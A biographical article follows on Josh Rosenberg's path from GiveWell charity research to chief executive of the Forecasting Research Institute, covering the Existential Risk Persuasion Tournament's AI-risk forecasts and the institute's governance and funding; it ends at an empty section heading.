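# Josh Rosenberg: from GiveWell to chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute

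## Education and charity research at GiveWell

Josh Rosenberg is the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a US nonprofit formed in 2022 that develops and tests methods for forecasting high-stakes questions, including the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its studies often compare the forecasts of superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate probability forecasts in earlier tournaments. Domain experts specialise in the subject of the forecast, such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons, regardless of their forecasting record. Many of the questions concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity's prospects never recover. Rosenberg came to this field from GiveWell, a US research organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, mostly in global health, and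 directs donations to them.

### Pomona College and a summer internship

Rosenberg attended Pomona College in California. The best evidence is a GiveWell blog post of 25 July 2011, *Somalia / East Africa famine relief donations*, which ends with a note that its author, Rosenberg, is a summer intern and a Pomona undergraduate. According to an unverified online career profile, he studied economics and philosophy there from 2009 to 2013, which fits the 2011 note.

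GiveWell had a seven-person team in the summer of 2011, two of them temporary (GiveWell, 2011). The United Nations had just declared a famine in two regions of Somalia, and Rosenberg set out to learn whether private donors could help. The July post advised most readers to wait for more research and suggested Doctors Without Borders to those who wanted to give immediately.

By the end of August, GiveWell's advice had become more sceptical. In its *Somalia famine* update, it credited most of the work to its intern and declined to recommend giving to Somalia over everyday aid. The militant group al-Shabaab governed much of the famine zone and had banned many Western charities from it. The charities that could still work there would probably spend whatever they could on the crisis anyway, so an extra donation might in effect fund other work. Several charities had answered detailed questions with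 budget lines such as $5 million for water and sanitation, without saying what they would build or where.

### How GiveWell chose a top charity

According to the career profile, Rosenberg started as a research analyst in 2013 and became a senior research analyst in 2015. In those years, GiveWell published a short list of "top charities" before each December, when many people donate. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with GiveWell, summarised the criteria in *GiveDirectly*, its record of a December 2014 grant: a programme with a strong track record and excellent cost-effectiveness, an ability to expand with more money, and exceptional transparency.

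Analysts assessed a programme before they assessed the charity. They read the trials and wrote up their findings in an "intervention report". In his plan for 2015, a post for GiveWell (2015), Rosenberg lists what the successful programmes had in common. They had strong evidence behind them, preferably from several good studies, and cost very little per person. Their effects did not depend much on where researchers had tested them, which favoured health over education. A charity could copy the tested version closely, and its staff could easily check an early result, such as nets delivered or pills taken.

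Next, staff checked whether the charity delivered the programme to the people it meant to reach. They then built a cost-effectiveness model that put deaths averted and income gained on one scale and expressed the result as a multiple of giving the same money to very poor households. This required judging how much a child's life counts against higher incomes, and the results were sensitive to that judgement. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* reported that the estimate for bed nets had fallen from about ten times cash to about four times within half a year, partly because staff had changed their minds about that trade-off and partly because nets were now going to countries with less malaria.

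Finally, GiveWell judged how much more money the charity could use, which it calls "room for more funding". By 2016 it expressed this judgement in probabilities. "Execution level 1" was the amount at which a charity would still have a 50% chance of being short of money in the coming year. The chance was 20% at level 2 and 5% at level 3. For the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, level 1 was $87 million and level 3 was $200 million.

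### Rosenberg's assessments of GiveWell's work

The blog's author archive, *All posts by Josh Rosenberg*, includes two reviews of GiveWell's own performance and the plan that came between them. The first review (GiveWell, 2015) covers 2014. Donors gave about $28 million to recommended charities that year, including $12.7 million from donors other than Good Ventures, and staff finished four new charity reviews, up from one in 2013. Rosenberg called the year excellent overall but also listed failures. GiveWell had hoped to finish four nearly complete intervention reports and produce 5 to 10 new ones, but it published only two of the four and none of the new ones. Rosenberg wrote that the target had been arbitrary and that researchers, with less help from senior staff, had struggled to decide which of many possible questions to pursue.

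A mistake in timing had a larger effect on where the money went. GiveWell advised Good Ventures on its grants in mid-November, while staff were still debating the facts. If it had finished the analysis first, GiveWell would probably have recommended relatively more for the Against Malaria Foundation and less for GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Rosenberg thought the mistake did minimal harm, since GiveWell adjusted its advice to the public afterwards. The models were also hard to follow. The estimate for one deworming charity depended partly on the share of pills that went to children, and at the end of the year staff still knew less about that share than they could have.

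In spring 2016, Rosenberg wrote another post for GiveWell assessing the results of the 2015 plan, which had promised to fix earlier problems. Donations had risen to more than $100 million. He conceded that most of this would have come with much less research, because keeping up with the existing top charities would have produced the same list. GiveWell had published two intervention reports, both based largely on work done in 2014, and had not reached a decision on any new candidate. Few people could follow the whole cost-effectiveness model, because different people had decided on key inputs at different times.

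GiveWell's staff grew from 11 at the end of 2013 to 32 two years later. Rosenberg weighted everyone's time by seniority and found that the amount spent on charity research had stayed at about 0.9 of one founder's full-time work. Most of the growth had gone to hiring and training and to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making effort then housed inside GiveWell. Rosenberg and Natalie Crispin had taken over research management from GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld, and by the end of 2015 they managed 10 researchers. One reader commented that output so far behind headcount suggested some dysfunction in hiring or management. Rosenberg replied that the main reasons were that senior staff had moved to Open Philanthropy and new staff needed time to learn the work.

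These are GiveWell's verdicts on its own work, and the manager who wrote them shared responsibility for the results. Later events give Rosenberg's defence some support. The END Fund and Sightsavers, two deworming organisations that GiveWell began to evaluate in 2015 without reaching a conclusion, both joined its list of top charities in November 2016.

### The $25 million grant to GiveDirectly

In August 2015 Good Ventures gave GiveDirectly $25 million on GiveWell's advice, a grant that GiveDirectly's *Announcing $25M grant from Good Ventures* (2015) describes as unrestricted. Rosenberg explained the reasoning in GiveWell's *Good Ventures’ $25 million grant to GiveDirectly*. About $6 million to $9 million would pay for a marketing team over three to four years. The remaining $16 million to $19 million would fund cash transfers, partly through joint projects with governments and aid agencies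 that would test other aid programmes against cash. If either effort worked, it could draw in far more money than the grant.

According to the post, GiveDirectly had earlier told GiveWell that it saw no promising use for extra growth funding, and changed its view only after repeated prompting. GiveWell had also mentioned a figure of around $20 million in advance, which Rosenberg thought had probably anchored the charity's proposals. He called the fundraising plan a risky bet and said GiveWell would make a first assessment after the 2016 giving season. For the partnerships, he said one major agreement would probably count as success.

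By November 2016 GiveDirectly seemed to have met that test. GiveWell reported a randomised trial in Rwanda comparing another aid programme with cash, funded by a large institutional funder and Google.org, and said the Good Ventures money would fund more such studies. Fundraising looked weaker. GiveWell expected GiveDirectly to fall $28 million short of what its four field teams could hand out in 2017, and to shrink somewhat as a result. The shortfall was partly due to large donors moving to GiveDirectly's new basic-income experiment, so it is weak evidence of how well the marketing team performed.

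### Malaria Consortium, 2016

The GiveWell recommendation most closely linked to Rosenberg is Malaria Consortium, a nonprofit that works against malaria in Africa and Asia. GiveWell endorsed one of its programmes, seasonal malaria chemoprevention. Health workers give children aged 3 to 59 months a three-day course of two antimalarial drugs, once a month for up to four months, in places where most malaria occurs during the rainy season. The charity approached GiveWell in January 2016, and GiveWell's staff considered about a dozen of its programmes before choosing this one. GiveWell (2016) published the first review that November.

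Seven randomised controlled trials had found that the drugs substantially reduce cases of malaria. But the trials were too small to detect any effect on deaths, as GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2017) notes. Any estimate of lives saved therefore depends on the assumption that fewer cases mean fewer deaths.

It was harder to determine whether the drugs reached the children. Household surveys in seven countries after the 2015 season found that 87% of eligible children had received at least one monthly course, 66% had received three and 46% had received all four. Malaria Consortium pointed out that some decline is expected, because if each child has an 88% chance of treatment in any month, only about 60% (0.88⁴) will receive every course. This doesn't explain the whole drop to 46%. Health workers' records showed much higher overall coverage, at about 91%. GiveWell preferred the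 surveys, partly because they sometimes produced unflattering results.

An outside study estimated that four months of protection cost $3.45 to $6.07 per additional child where a programme was already running. GiveWell's estimate was about $9.37, because it added research, start-up and government costs and used the lower survey figures for the number of children reached. It modelled the programme as roughly four times as cost-effective as cash transfers, level with bed nets. GiveWell guessed that Malaria Consortium could use at least another $30 million over three to four years.

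GiveWell nevertheless recommended that Good Ventures give only $5 million that year, citing its own limited knowledge of the charity. Nobody from GiveWell had visited the programme or seen its budget, and staff had not looked closely at the risk that mass treatment would lead to drug resistance, or that children would be more vulnerable to malaria once they grew too old for the drugs.

According to the career profile, Rosenberg played a key role in this recommendation, which led to more than $200 million in funding. GiveWell's records support the claim about his role. *A conversation with Dr. Ebenezer Sheshi Baba and Madeleine Marasciulo* (2016), GiveWell's notes of a call on 9 November 2016, lists him as the only participant from GiveWell. The call covered weaknesses in the coverage data. Health workers' records showed coverage 15 to 20% higher than the surveys did, partly because families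 from outside the treatment areas came in to get the drugs and then went home. Malaria Consortium had started to inspect used blister packs to see whether children had taken the tablets left for days two and three, and apparently over 90% of those who took the first dose under supervision had. The charity wanted several checks at once because a caregiver who distrusted the drugs could empty the pack without giving them to the child.

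Rosenberg also handled the follow-up. GiveWell's *A conversation with Malaria Consortium, January 19, 2017* (2017) records a call he took about another of the charity's programmes, a drug for severe malaria, and GiveWell's *A conversation with Diego Moroso, April 25, 2017* (2017) records one about coverage and drug resistance. All this suggests that he was a leading investigator, but it is not known who wrote the review or who had the final say.

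The $200 million is, if anything, too low for the programme as a whole. GiveWell (2026) reported in *Generating Evidence for the Future of Malaria Prevention* that it had recommended more than $500 million in grants since 2016. Most of that came well after the first review. Malaria Consortium reported $27.9 million over three years from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, and copies of the funder's records in Longterm Wiki's *Malaria Consortium* pages show a further $26.6 million in December 2018 and $27.1 million in December 2020. Both of these later grants followed GiveWell's advice at the time, so the credit belongs to the many people who renewed the recommendations over the years as well as to the 2016 investigation.

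Some of the money also paid for treatment that children would have received anyway. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) put the chance that other funders would have stepped in at 10% to 65%, depending on the place. After adjusting for this, it estimated that the programme cost $2,000 to $7,000 per death averted, making it 10 to 28 times as cost-effective as giving cash. The increase from the earlier estimate of four times reflects changes to the model as well as new evidence. However, a large study of the programme in ordinary use found that malaria cases fell by 25% to 55%, compared with 75% in the trials.

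The call notes confirm that Rosenberg was a senior research analyst in 2016 and 2017. His later posts appear only in the career profile, which lists him as senior research manager from 2019, with a team of more than 20, and senior advisor from 2021.

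## The move from global health to forecasting existential risk

Rosenberg took an interest in existential risk several years before he left charity research. His own giving is the best record of this. GiveWell published a post every December from 2013 in which staff explained where they planned to donate, and Rosenberg wrote an entry each year until 2019.

### Personal donations, 2013 to 2019

In GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2017* (2017), Rosenberg planned to give 80% of that year's donations to GiveWell's top charities, 10% to charities for farm animals and 10% to a long-term future fund. The fund pools money from effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their donations, and a specialist chooses the grants. Rosenberg wrote that he wanted future generations to thrive, and linked to a podcast on the moral case for helping them. He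 expected the fund to use the money well because he had followed Open Philanthropy's work. He split his giving partly to show that he took several causes seriously and partly to make himself keep studying them. He reserved most of the money for global health because GiveWell's charities had the most pressing funding gaps he knew of.

His plans changed over the seven years as follows.

| Year | GiveWell's recommended charities | Animal welfare | Long-term future | Other |
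|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 50% | – | – | 50% saved for the next year |
| 2014 | 100% | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 95% | – | – | 5% undecided, probably farm animals |
| 2016 | 65% | 5% | – | 30% to a political campaign |
| 2017 | 80% | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2018 | 80% | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2019 | 80% | 10% | 10% | – |

Rosenberg's early donations stayed close to GiveWell's own work. In GiveWell's post for 2013, he wrote that he was in his first year out of college, which agrees with the career profile. He gave half his budget to GiveDirectly and saved the rest in case better options appeared, then gave everything, including the savings, to the charities GiveWell recommended in 2014. By GiveWell's post for 2015, he was setting aside 5% for other causes because he thought he might be missing something by spending so much time thinking within GiveWell's framework.

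Catastrophic risk first comes up in GiveWell's post for 2016. Rosenberg had considered organisations that try to prevent global catastrophes but did not feel confident enough in any of them to donate. He also strongly wanted to help people tangibly in the near term. In the same entry, he called himself the main researcher on the review for the Malaria Consortium recommendation and warned that this might have biased him in the charity's favour. Of that year's decisions, he was least sure of GiveWell's choice not to put more money into the charity's malaria drugs.

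In GiveWell's post on staff donations for 2018, Rosenberg had not chosen a recipient for the long-term share and thought he might enter it into a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random winner decides where all of it goes. In the post for 2019, he intended that share for reducing global catastrophic risks. He said he found the moral arguments compelling but had struggled to find promising opportunities, so he planned to put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor picks a charity. He has no entry in *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2020* (2020), but staff volunteered for these posts, so his absence doesn't show when he decided to leave GiveWell.

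Rosenberg's donations are weak evidence that he was planning a career change. James Snowden, a colleague, announced the same 80/10/10 split by cause in 2017, and three years later he was still working at GiveWell and giving everything to its top charities. Rosenberg's entries show that he had come to care about the long-term future and that he could not find charities in that area with the kind of evidence he was used to. They do not suggest that he wanted to work on the problem himself, and they do not mention forecasting.

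### Rosenberg's own explanation

In about early 2026, Rosenberg wrote that a major reason he entered forecasting research was that many people were making "very intense claims" about what AI would soon do to the world. He wanted to bring as much rigour and reflection to those claims as possible. He was answering a critic of the field in a post titled *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. No interview or talk from the time of the move is known to explain it.

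This evidence is direct but limited. Rosenberg was writing more than four years after the move, as the head of an institute whose funding the critic had questioned, and by then most of that institute's money went to AI projects. He may have remembered AI as mattering more to him in 2021 than it did at the time. He named it as a major reason, so there may have been others, but those have to be inferred. GiveWell had trained him to put numbers on uncertain judgements and to ask how anyone would know if they were wrong, and he had found few people in existential risk who could answer that question. In the same post, Rosenberg said that forecasting's impact was still far from what he had long dreamed it would be, which suggests that he had been interested in the method itself for some time.

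### With Tetlock's group at the University of Pennsylvania

Rosenberg became a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania in 2021. According to the career profile, he became a senior advisor to GiveWell the same year, so the move was probably gradual. At Pennsylvania he worked with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the first superforecasters. Tetlock received a planning grant from Open Philanthropy that October. The group also included Ezra Karger, an economist with experience as a superforecaster. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* introduces him as FRI's research director.

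The clearest evidence of Rosenberg's own work in this period is a critique he edited in March 2022, *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (Scoblic, 2022). Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a forecasting team called Samotsvety had estimated the chance that a nuclear strike would kill a resident of London. It found the risk extremely low and advised against leaving large cities. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy researcher who had worked in the US Senate on the approval of New START, an arms treaty with Russia, called the team's reasoning questionable. In a note introducing the critique, Rosenberg explained that he was working with Tetlock's team to improve forecasting, in part by getting subject experts and generalist forecasters to talk to each other more.

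He also helped Scoblic answer the forecasters' objections, including one about how to average other people's estimates. Scoblic had used the arithmetic mean, which a single high estimate can dominate. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean is 1%. Scoblic accepted that using the geometric mean would lower his own figure somewhat.

They disagreed more about how to set a starting probability when there is almost no history to go on. A forecaster might treat all possible outcomes as equally likely, but the result then depends on how the outcomes are listed. If the list contains five ways for a nuclear exchange to stay contained and one way for it to spread, a large war will look unlikely from the start. Scoblic preferred to break the question into steps, beginning with the chance of conventional fighting between NATO and Russia, which both sides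 have a long record of avoiding. He also asked whether anyone had tested the forecasters' models on other rare events. The much larger project that Tetlock's group started that June had the same problem.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes, and tried to change one another's minds.

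The organisers looked for experts through university departments, company laboratories and groups that work on existential risk. They also advertised online and screened the applicants. They chose 80 experts: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 who studied existential risk in general. The other 89 participants were superforecasters.

Each participant first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Participants then joined teams, argued over the questions in writing and revised their forecasts. Next, teams saw other teams' arguments, and everyone could revise again before giving a final forecast. Some of the 172 questions would have an answer within two or three years, while others were about 2050 or 2100.

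For the near-term questions, the organisers could reward accuracy in the usual way, by waiting for the answers. That wasn't practical for questions about 2100, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers rewarded them for getting close. The idea is that a person who expects the others to think carefully will do best by thinking carefully too, because good reasoning should lead people to similar answers. The organisers also rewarded persuasive explanations.

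An obvious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards knowledge of what people believe, so if a whole group shares a mistake, the member who predicts that mistake wins. It also doesn't score a participant's own forecast for 2100, only their guesses about everyone else's. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute still listed the method among the ideas it planned to explore.

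That launch post mentions "over 200" participants, but the later reports give 169 (80 plus 89). The post appeared while the team was still working through the data, and it doesn't break the number down. The higher number may include people who signed up but dropped out too early to be useful, though this is a guess. The 169 figure is the better one to use because the published results are based on it.

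FRI released the results in July 2023 with *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger is the first author of the full report, Rosenberg the second and Tetlock the last. This order suggests that Rosenberg had a large part in the work, but it does not show which parts of the design or analysis he did.

The report counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* page, the experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

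Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. This is odd, because each side had reason to treat the other's opinion as evidence. A superforecaster who learns that specialists are eight times more worried should presumably become a little more worried, and the specialist a little less. Participants may have already known the main arguments and made up their minds about them. They may have felt little pressure to change their forecasts, because a forecast about 2100 carries no risk of embarrassment. The superforecasters may also have started from the fact that humanity has survived so far, and the experts from particular ways that could change. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* introduces the XPT as an attempt to address the lack of consensus about AI risk. A later FRI study brought together people who disagreed about AI to find out why.

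There are good reasons to be careful with the medians. The experts were volunteers, and many had chosen to work on existential risk because they were already worried about it. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A different set of AI researchers might have given lower numbers. The forecasts were also completed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

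Other critics think the superforecasters were wrong. In a reply to Rosenberg's 2026 post, one reader called their 1% chance of extinction from AI "ludicrous" and said nobody should base decisions on it. The reader had the wrong number, since 1% was the estimate for all causes, but the estimate for AI was even lower, which strengthens the complaint. However, the objection assumes that the true risk is high, and the two groups could not agree on whether it is.

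### The 2025 accuracy check

Three years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute could score some of the forecasts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across the AI progress questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki.

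A standard way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast scores 0.95 and the experts' scores 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong, but both forecasts were poor. Rosenberg wrote that he was underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI progress, and that it would be more useful to find out which individuals to trust.

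The result is evidence against treating superforecasters as the safer guide on every subject, but it is weaker evidence for trusting the experts, who did no better across the full set of questions. Thirty-eight is also a small sample, and the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, so one period of unexpectedly fast progress can cause several wrong forecasts at once.

It is even harder to judge the forecasts for 2100 from these scores. Someone could correctly predict how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone, because that also depends on what AI systems would try to do and how well people could stop them. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger question, and Rosenberg reports that progress on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, was not a crux in the XPT. Someone who had expected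 slow progress and a low risk could therefore accept the surprise of 2025 without raising their estimate of the risk. He adds that this finding, along with forecasts that models would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund work on better benchmarks.

Even waiting until 2100 would do little to settle the matter. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then, and the experts gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03, whereas the Olympiad result favoured the experts by a ratio of 3.7.

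## The founding of the Forecasting Research Institute and the post of chief executive

FRI grew out of Tetlock's work at the University of Pennsylvania, which Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) had supported for years. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* records a grant of $500,000 in March 2016. A grant of $275,000 followed in October 2021. According to its *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*, this paid for a team under Tetlock to draw up a detailed plan for a possible large tournament, partly to learn how to get accurate forecasts about distant events. The XPT began eight months after that grant.

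FRI was legally formed in Delaware in 2022. It spent only $320 that year, according to Grantable, a site that compiles data from nonprofits' tax filings. The money for the XPT must therefore have come through another organisation, presumably the university.

Tegan McCaslin, a member of the team, publicly announced the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in a post on 13 December 2022. The post described earlier forecasting research as a proof of concept. It said researchers had measured accuracy under clean experimental conditions, but few organisations had learned to use the results. FRI set itself two aims.

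The first aim was to fill gaps in the science of forecasting, such as how to handle very unlikely events, outcomes that nobody will observe for decades, and subjects too complex for a single forecast. The second was to make forecasts useful to people making decisions, by writing questions that bear on those decisions, mapping important disagreements and finding out where forecasting helps most.

FRI planned several projects for the next two years. It wanted a quick, cheap test to identify accurate forecasters, and better ways to reward forecasts about the far future. It also planned to work with AI specialists to build "conditional trees", sets of earlier events chosen because they would indicate a higher or lower risk from AI. And it offered "epistemic audits" to help an organisation find the uncertainties and internal disagreements that affected its choices. Of these plans, the audits most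 resembled Rosenberg's reviews of GiveWell's own work.

The institute's plans have since changed somewhat. Its 2026 self-description, *About FRI*, puts panels of experts and skilled forecasters first and does not mention audits. It also lists conditional policy forecasts, which estimate how much a proposed policy would change a risk.

### Who founded it

Writers often call Rosenberg, Tetlock and Karger the co-founders of FRI, but the institute's own statements confirm this only for Tetlock. A 2025 FRI job advertisement, *Director of Communications*, calls the institute a nonprofit "co-founded by Chief Scientist Philip Tetlock" and doesn't name the others. The launch post lists a core team of six (Tetlock, Michael Page, Rosenberg, Karger, McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs) and calls none of them a founder. A notice on the blog Astral Codex Ten from the same month credits "Philip Tetlock and others".

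Rosenberg does not seem to insist on being called a founder. His biography in 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* describes him as chief executive of FRI and does not mention founding it. He was clearly one of the six people on the founding team, but Page, who ran FRI first, has at least as good a claim to be called a founder. "Member of the founding team" is the safest description of Rosenberg.

### The change of chief executive in 2023

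Rosenberg was FRI's second chief executive. FRI's tax filing for 2023, which Intellispect reproduces, lists Michael Page as chief executive and treasurer until July 2023 and Rosenberg in both posts after him. It gives no start date for Rosenberg, but he presumably took over that month or soon after, around the time FRI published the XPT results. Neither FRI nor the two men appear to have explained the change publicly.

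Page is almost certainly the person now known as Page Hedley. The Org's *Page Hedley*, an online career profile, lists Hedley as FRI's chief executive and senior advisor from December 2022 to July 2023, which matches the filing. It also lists a law degree from Cornell, a job as policy and ethics advisor at OpenAI, and a research fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's *Michael Page* lists the same degree and the same two jobs. Before becoming FRI's first chief executive, Hedley had founded and run Foretell, a CSET platform that collected forecasts on technology and security for policymakers.

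As of June 2026, Lawfare's *Page Hedley* still listed Hedley as a senior advisor at FRI. It also listed Hedley as a co-author of *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

### What the chief executive does

Rosenberg still held the post in November 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. FRI's tax filings and job advertisements give a fair idea of how its leaders divide the work, though it has not published a description of this.

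The 2024 filing, reproduced by the data site Siviq, lists Rosenberg as chief executive and treasurer, working 40 hours a week, and Tetlock as president, working 30. Tetlock is also FRI's chief scientist and a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Karger, the research director, is not listed as an officer in the filing. Astrid Sorflaten, the secretary, keeps the financial records.

This suggests that Tetlock and Karger lead on the science while Rosenberg runs the organisation, though he also writes research. The job advertisements support this. The director of communications, a new post in 2025, was to report directly to Rosenberg, and finalists would spend ten paid hours working closely with him on how to present one of FRI's studies. The director would also identify the policymakers most worth reaching and help pitch projects to funders.

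In early 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) posted a job advertisement, *Strategy Fellow*, for people to work with its senior leadership on its goals. They would look for grants, draft applications, and interview the people FRI hopes to influence about how they use its results and what would be more useful. An institute that wants to improve decisions needs this information, which it cannot get by counting its publications.

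### The board

FRI's board had five voting members in 2024: Rosenberg, Tetlock, Lyle Ungar, Jennifer Lerner and Eva Vivalt. Ungar is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lerner is a psychologist at Harvard who studies decision-making. Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, joined in February 2023. Karger was not a member.

The filing lists four of the five as independent. Under the tax rules, this mainly means that FRI does not pay them and has no significant business with them, so the four must include Tetlock, who is its president and works there most of the week. Only Ungar, Lerner and Vivalt are independent in the everyday sense, but they are a majority, so Rosenberg and Tetlock cannot outvote them.

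Board members must sign a conflict-of-interest statement every year and declare any new conflict immediately. FRI has its accounts audited and provides its financial statements on request.

### Staff and spending

FRI's spending rose by 60% between 2023 and 2024. Its income varies much more from year to year, because a three-year grant can appear in the accounts all at once.

| Year | Income | Spending | Staff costs | Assets at year end |
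|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5,352,800 | $320 | – | $5,352,480 |
| 2023 | $235,026 | $1,435,017 | $520,754 | $4,207,371 |
| 2024 | $3,099,314 | $2,293,916 | $886,493 | $5,071,589 |

The apparent loss of $1.2 million in 2023 was therefore no sign of trouble. FRI was spending money it had received the year before.

The number of staff is harder to establish. The filings for 2023 and 2024 use the same sentence to report growth to 8 full-time employees and more than 20 part-time and academic collaborators. FRI probably copied it from one year to the next, so it doesn't show how the team changed. Elsewhere, the 2024 filing reports no employees, because a payroll company formally employs the staff. It also reports 22 people working abroad, 19 of them in Europe. Staff costs, a better guide to the team's growth, rose by 70% in a year. FRI works entirely remotely and hires in most countries.

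Much of the budget goes to people outside the staff. In 2024 FRI paid forecasters about $502,000, more than a fifth of its total spending, and spent another $53,000 on recruiting participants. Its largest contractor, Quorum Research, received about $195,000 for the online platform FRI uses to run its studies. FRI also received donated services and facilities worth about $511,000, which are not counted in its total spending. Including these, the year's work cost about $2.8 million.

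### Reliance on one funder

In December 2022, Open Philanthropy gave FRI two start-up grants totalling $6,305,675 over three years to build a forecasting platform and test different techniques. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes the next large award, two grants made in February 2025 and worth $10,080,000 over three years. These were for research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks and the search for early warning signs. Smaller grants paid for particular projects.

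| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Start-up support, December 2022 | $6,305,675 |
| Project with forecasters who disagree about AI risk | $150,000 |
| Prize for the XPT report | $75,000 |
| Analysis of accuracy in past forecasting competitions | $60,000 |
| Benchmark of AI systems' forecasting, with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory | $100,000 |
| Panel of AI experts, over two years | $1,071,000 |
| General support, February 2025 | $10,080,000 |

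These total about $17.8 million. On its home page, *Advancing the science of forecasting for the public good*, FRI acknowledges Coefficient Giving and "other philanthropic foundations", which it does not name there.

All donations to FRI before 2024 probably came on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, with nothing from the other funders. Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, another compilation of nonprofit data, lists a grant of $2,676,400 from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. FRI's income for 2022 was exactly twice that amount, which is consistent with two equal grants. In 2023 it received $225,000 in donations, exactly the sum of the XPT prize and the grant for the project on AI disagreements.

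This dependence could affect FRI's legal status. A US public charity normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, and a gift from any one private donor counts toward that third only up to 2% of total support. FRI's public share for 2022 to 2024 works out to about 30%. New charities are exempt from the test for their first five years, and a charity that falls short can still qualify under a looser test, so the figure gives FRI a reason to find more donors but doesn't immediately threaten its status.

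The funder's effect on the research is harder to judge, but there is no sign that it has dictated a result. The XPT superforecasters' very low estimate of the risk from AI was awkward for Open Philanthropy, which spends heavily on reducing that risk, yet it still awarded a prize for the report. The experts' estimate was much higher, though, so the report didn't clearly go against the funder's view.

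A funder is more likely to influence which questions FRI studies. The grants for the panel of AI experts and the benchmark both came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. FRI proposed the benchmark in response to a call for projects that test AI agents on important real-world tasks. Donors have also placed more restrictions on FRI's money. At the end of 2023 FRI could spend all its net assets as it chose, but a year later donors had restricted 53% of its net assets to particular purposes or periods.

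FRI also has an interest in concluding that forecasting is worth funding, whoever its funders are. If its studies showed that forecasts rarely improve decisions, publishing them would put its income at risk. Any institute devoted to a single method has this problem, but it is worse when one funder could remove most of the budget by changing its mind.

Rosenberg also has a personal connection to Open Philanthropy, because he worked at GiveWell when Open Philanthropy was still part of it. That may have helped him raise money, but it also makes him closer to the people who decide on the grants.

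FRI does not appear to have directly answered the concern about a single funder. Its safeguards are the conflict-of-interest rules and the outside majority on its board, and it said in 2025 that it wanted to be known as a "leading independent research institute". Having more large donors would protect its independence more than any of these.

### The board of 80,000 Hours

Rosenberg also sits on the board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that could help solve the world's most pressing problems. The appointment became public in May 2025, after 80,000 Hours separated from Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed it, and set up two legal entities, each with its own board. The board of 80,000 Hours Limited, which runs the core operations, consisted of three other people, so Rosenberg's seat was probably at the 80,000 Hours Foundation. He was still a director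 in November 2026.

His biography there also supports the unverified career profile's account of his degree and his later posts at GiveWell. Rosenberg may have supplied these details himself, but an organisation he helps to govern has published them under its own name.

The 80,000 Hours board seat brings Rosenberg closer to people with a firm position on AI. When it announced the new boards, 80,000 Hours said it had sharpened its focus on careers that help make AI go well, which assumes that the risks deserve urgent attention. FRI studies how large those risks are. Rosenberg's fellow directors include Alex Lawsen, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, and Anna Weldon, who is chief of staff at GiveWell and used to work at Coefficient Giving. None of this shows bias in FRI's studies, and experience in running a research organisation is an ordinary reason to invite someone onto a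 board. But readers who already doubt FRI's distance from its main funder will see the same small network in these connections.

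## Research on AI risk and AI progress since 2023

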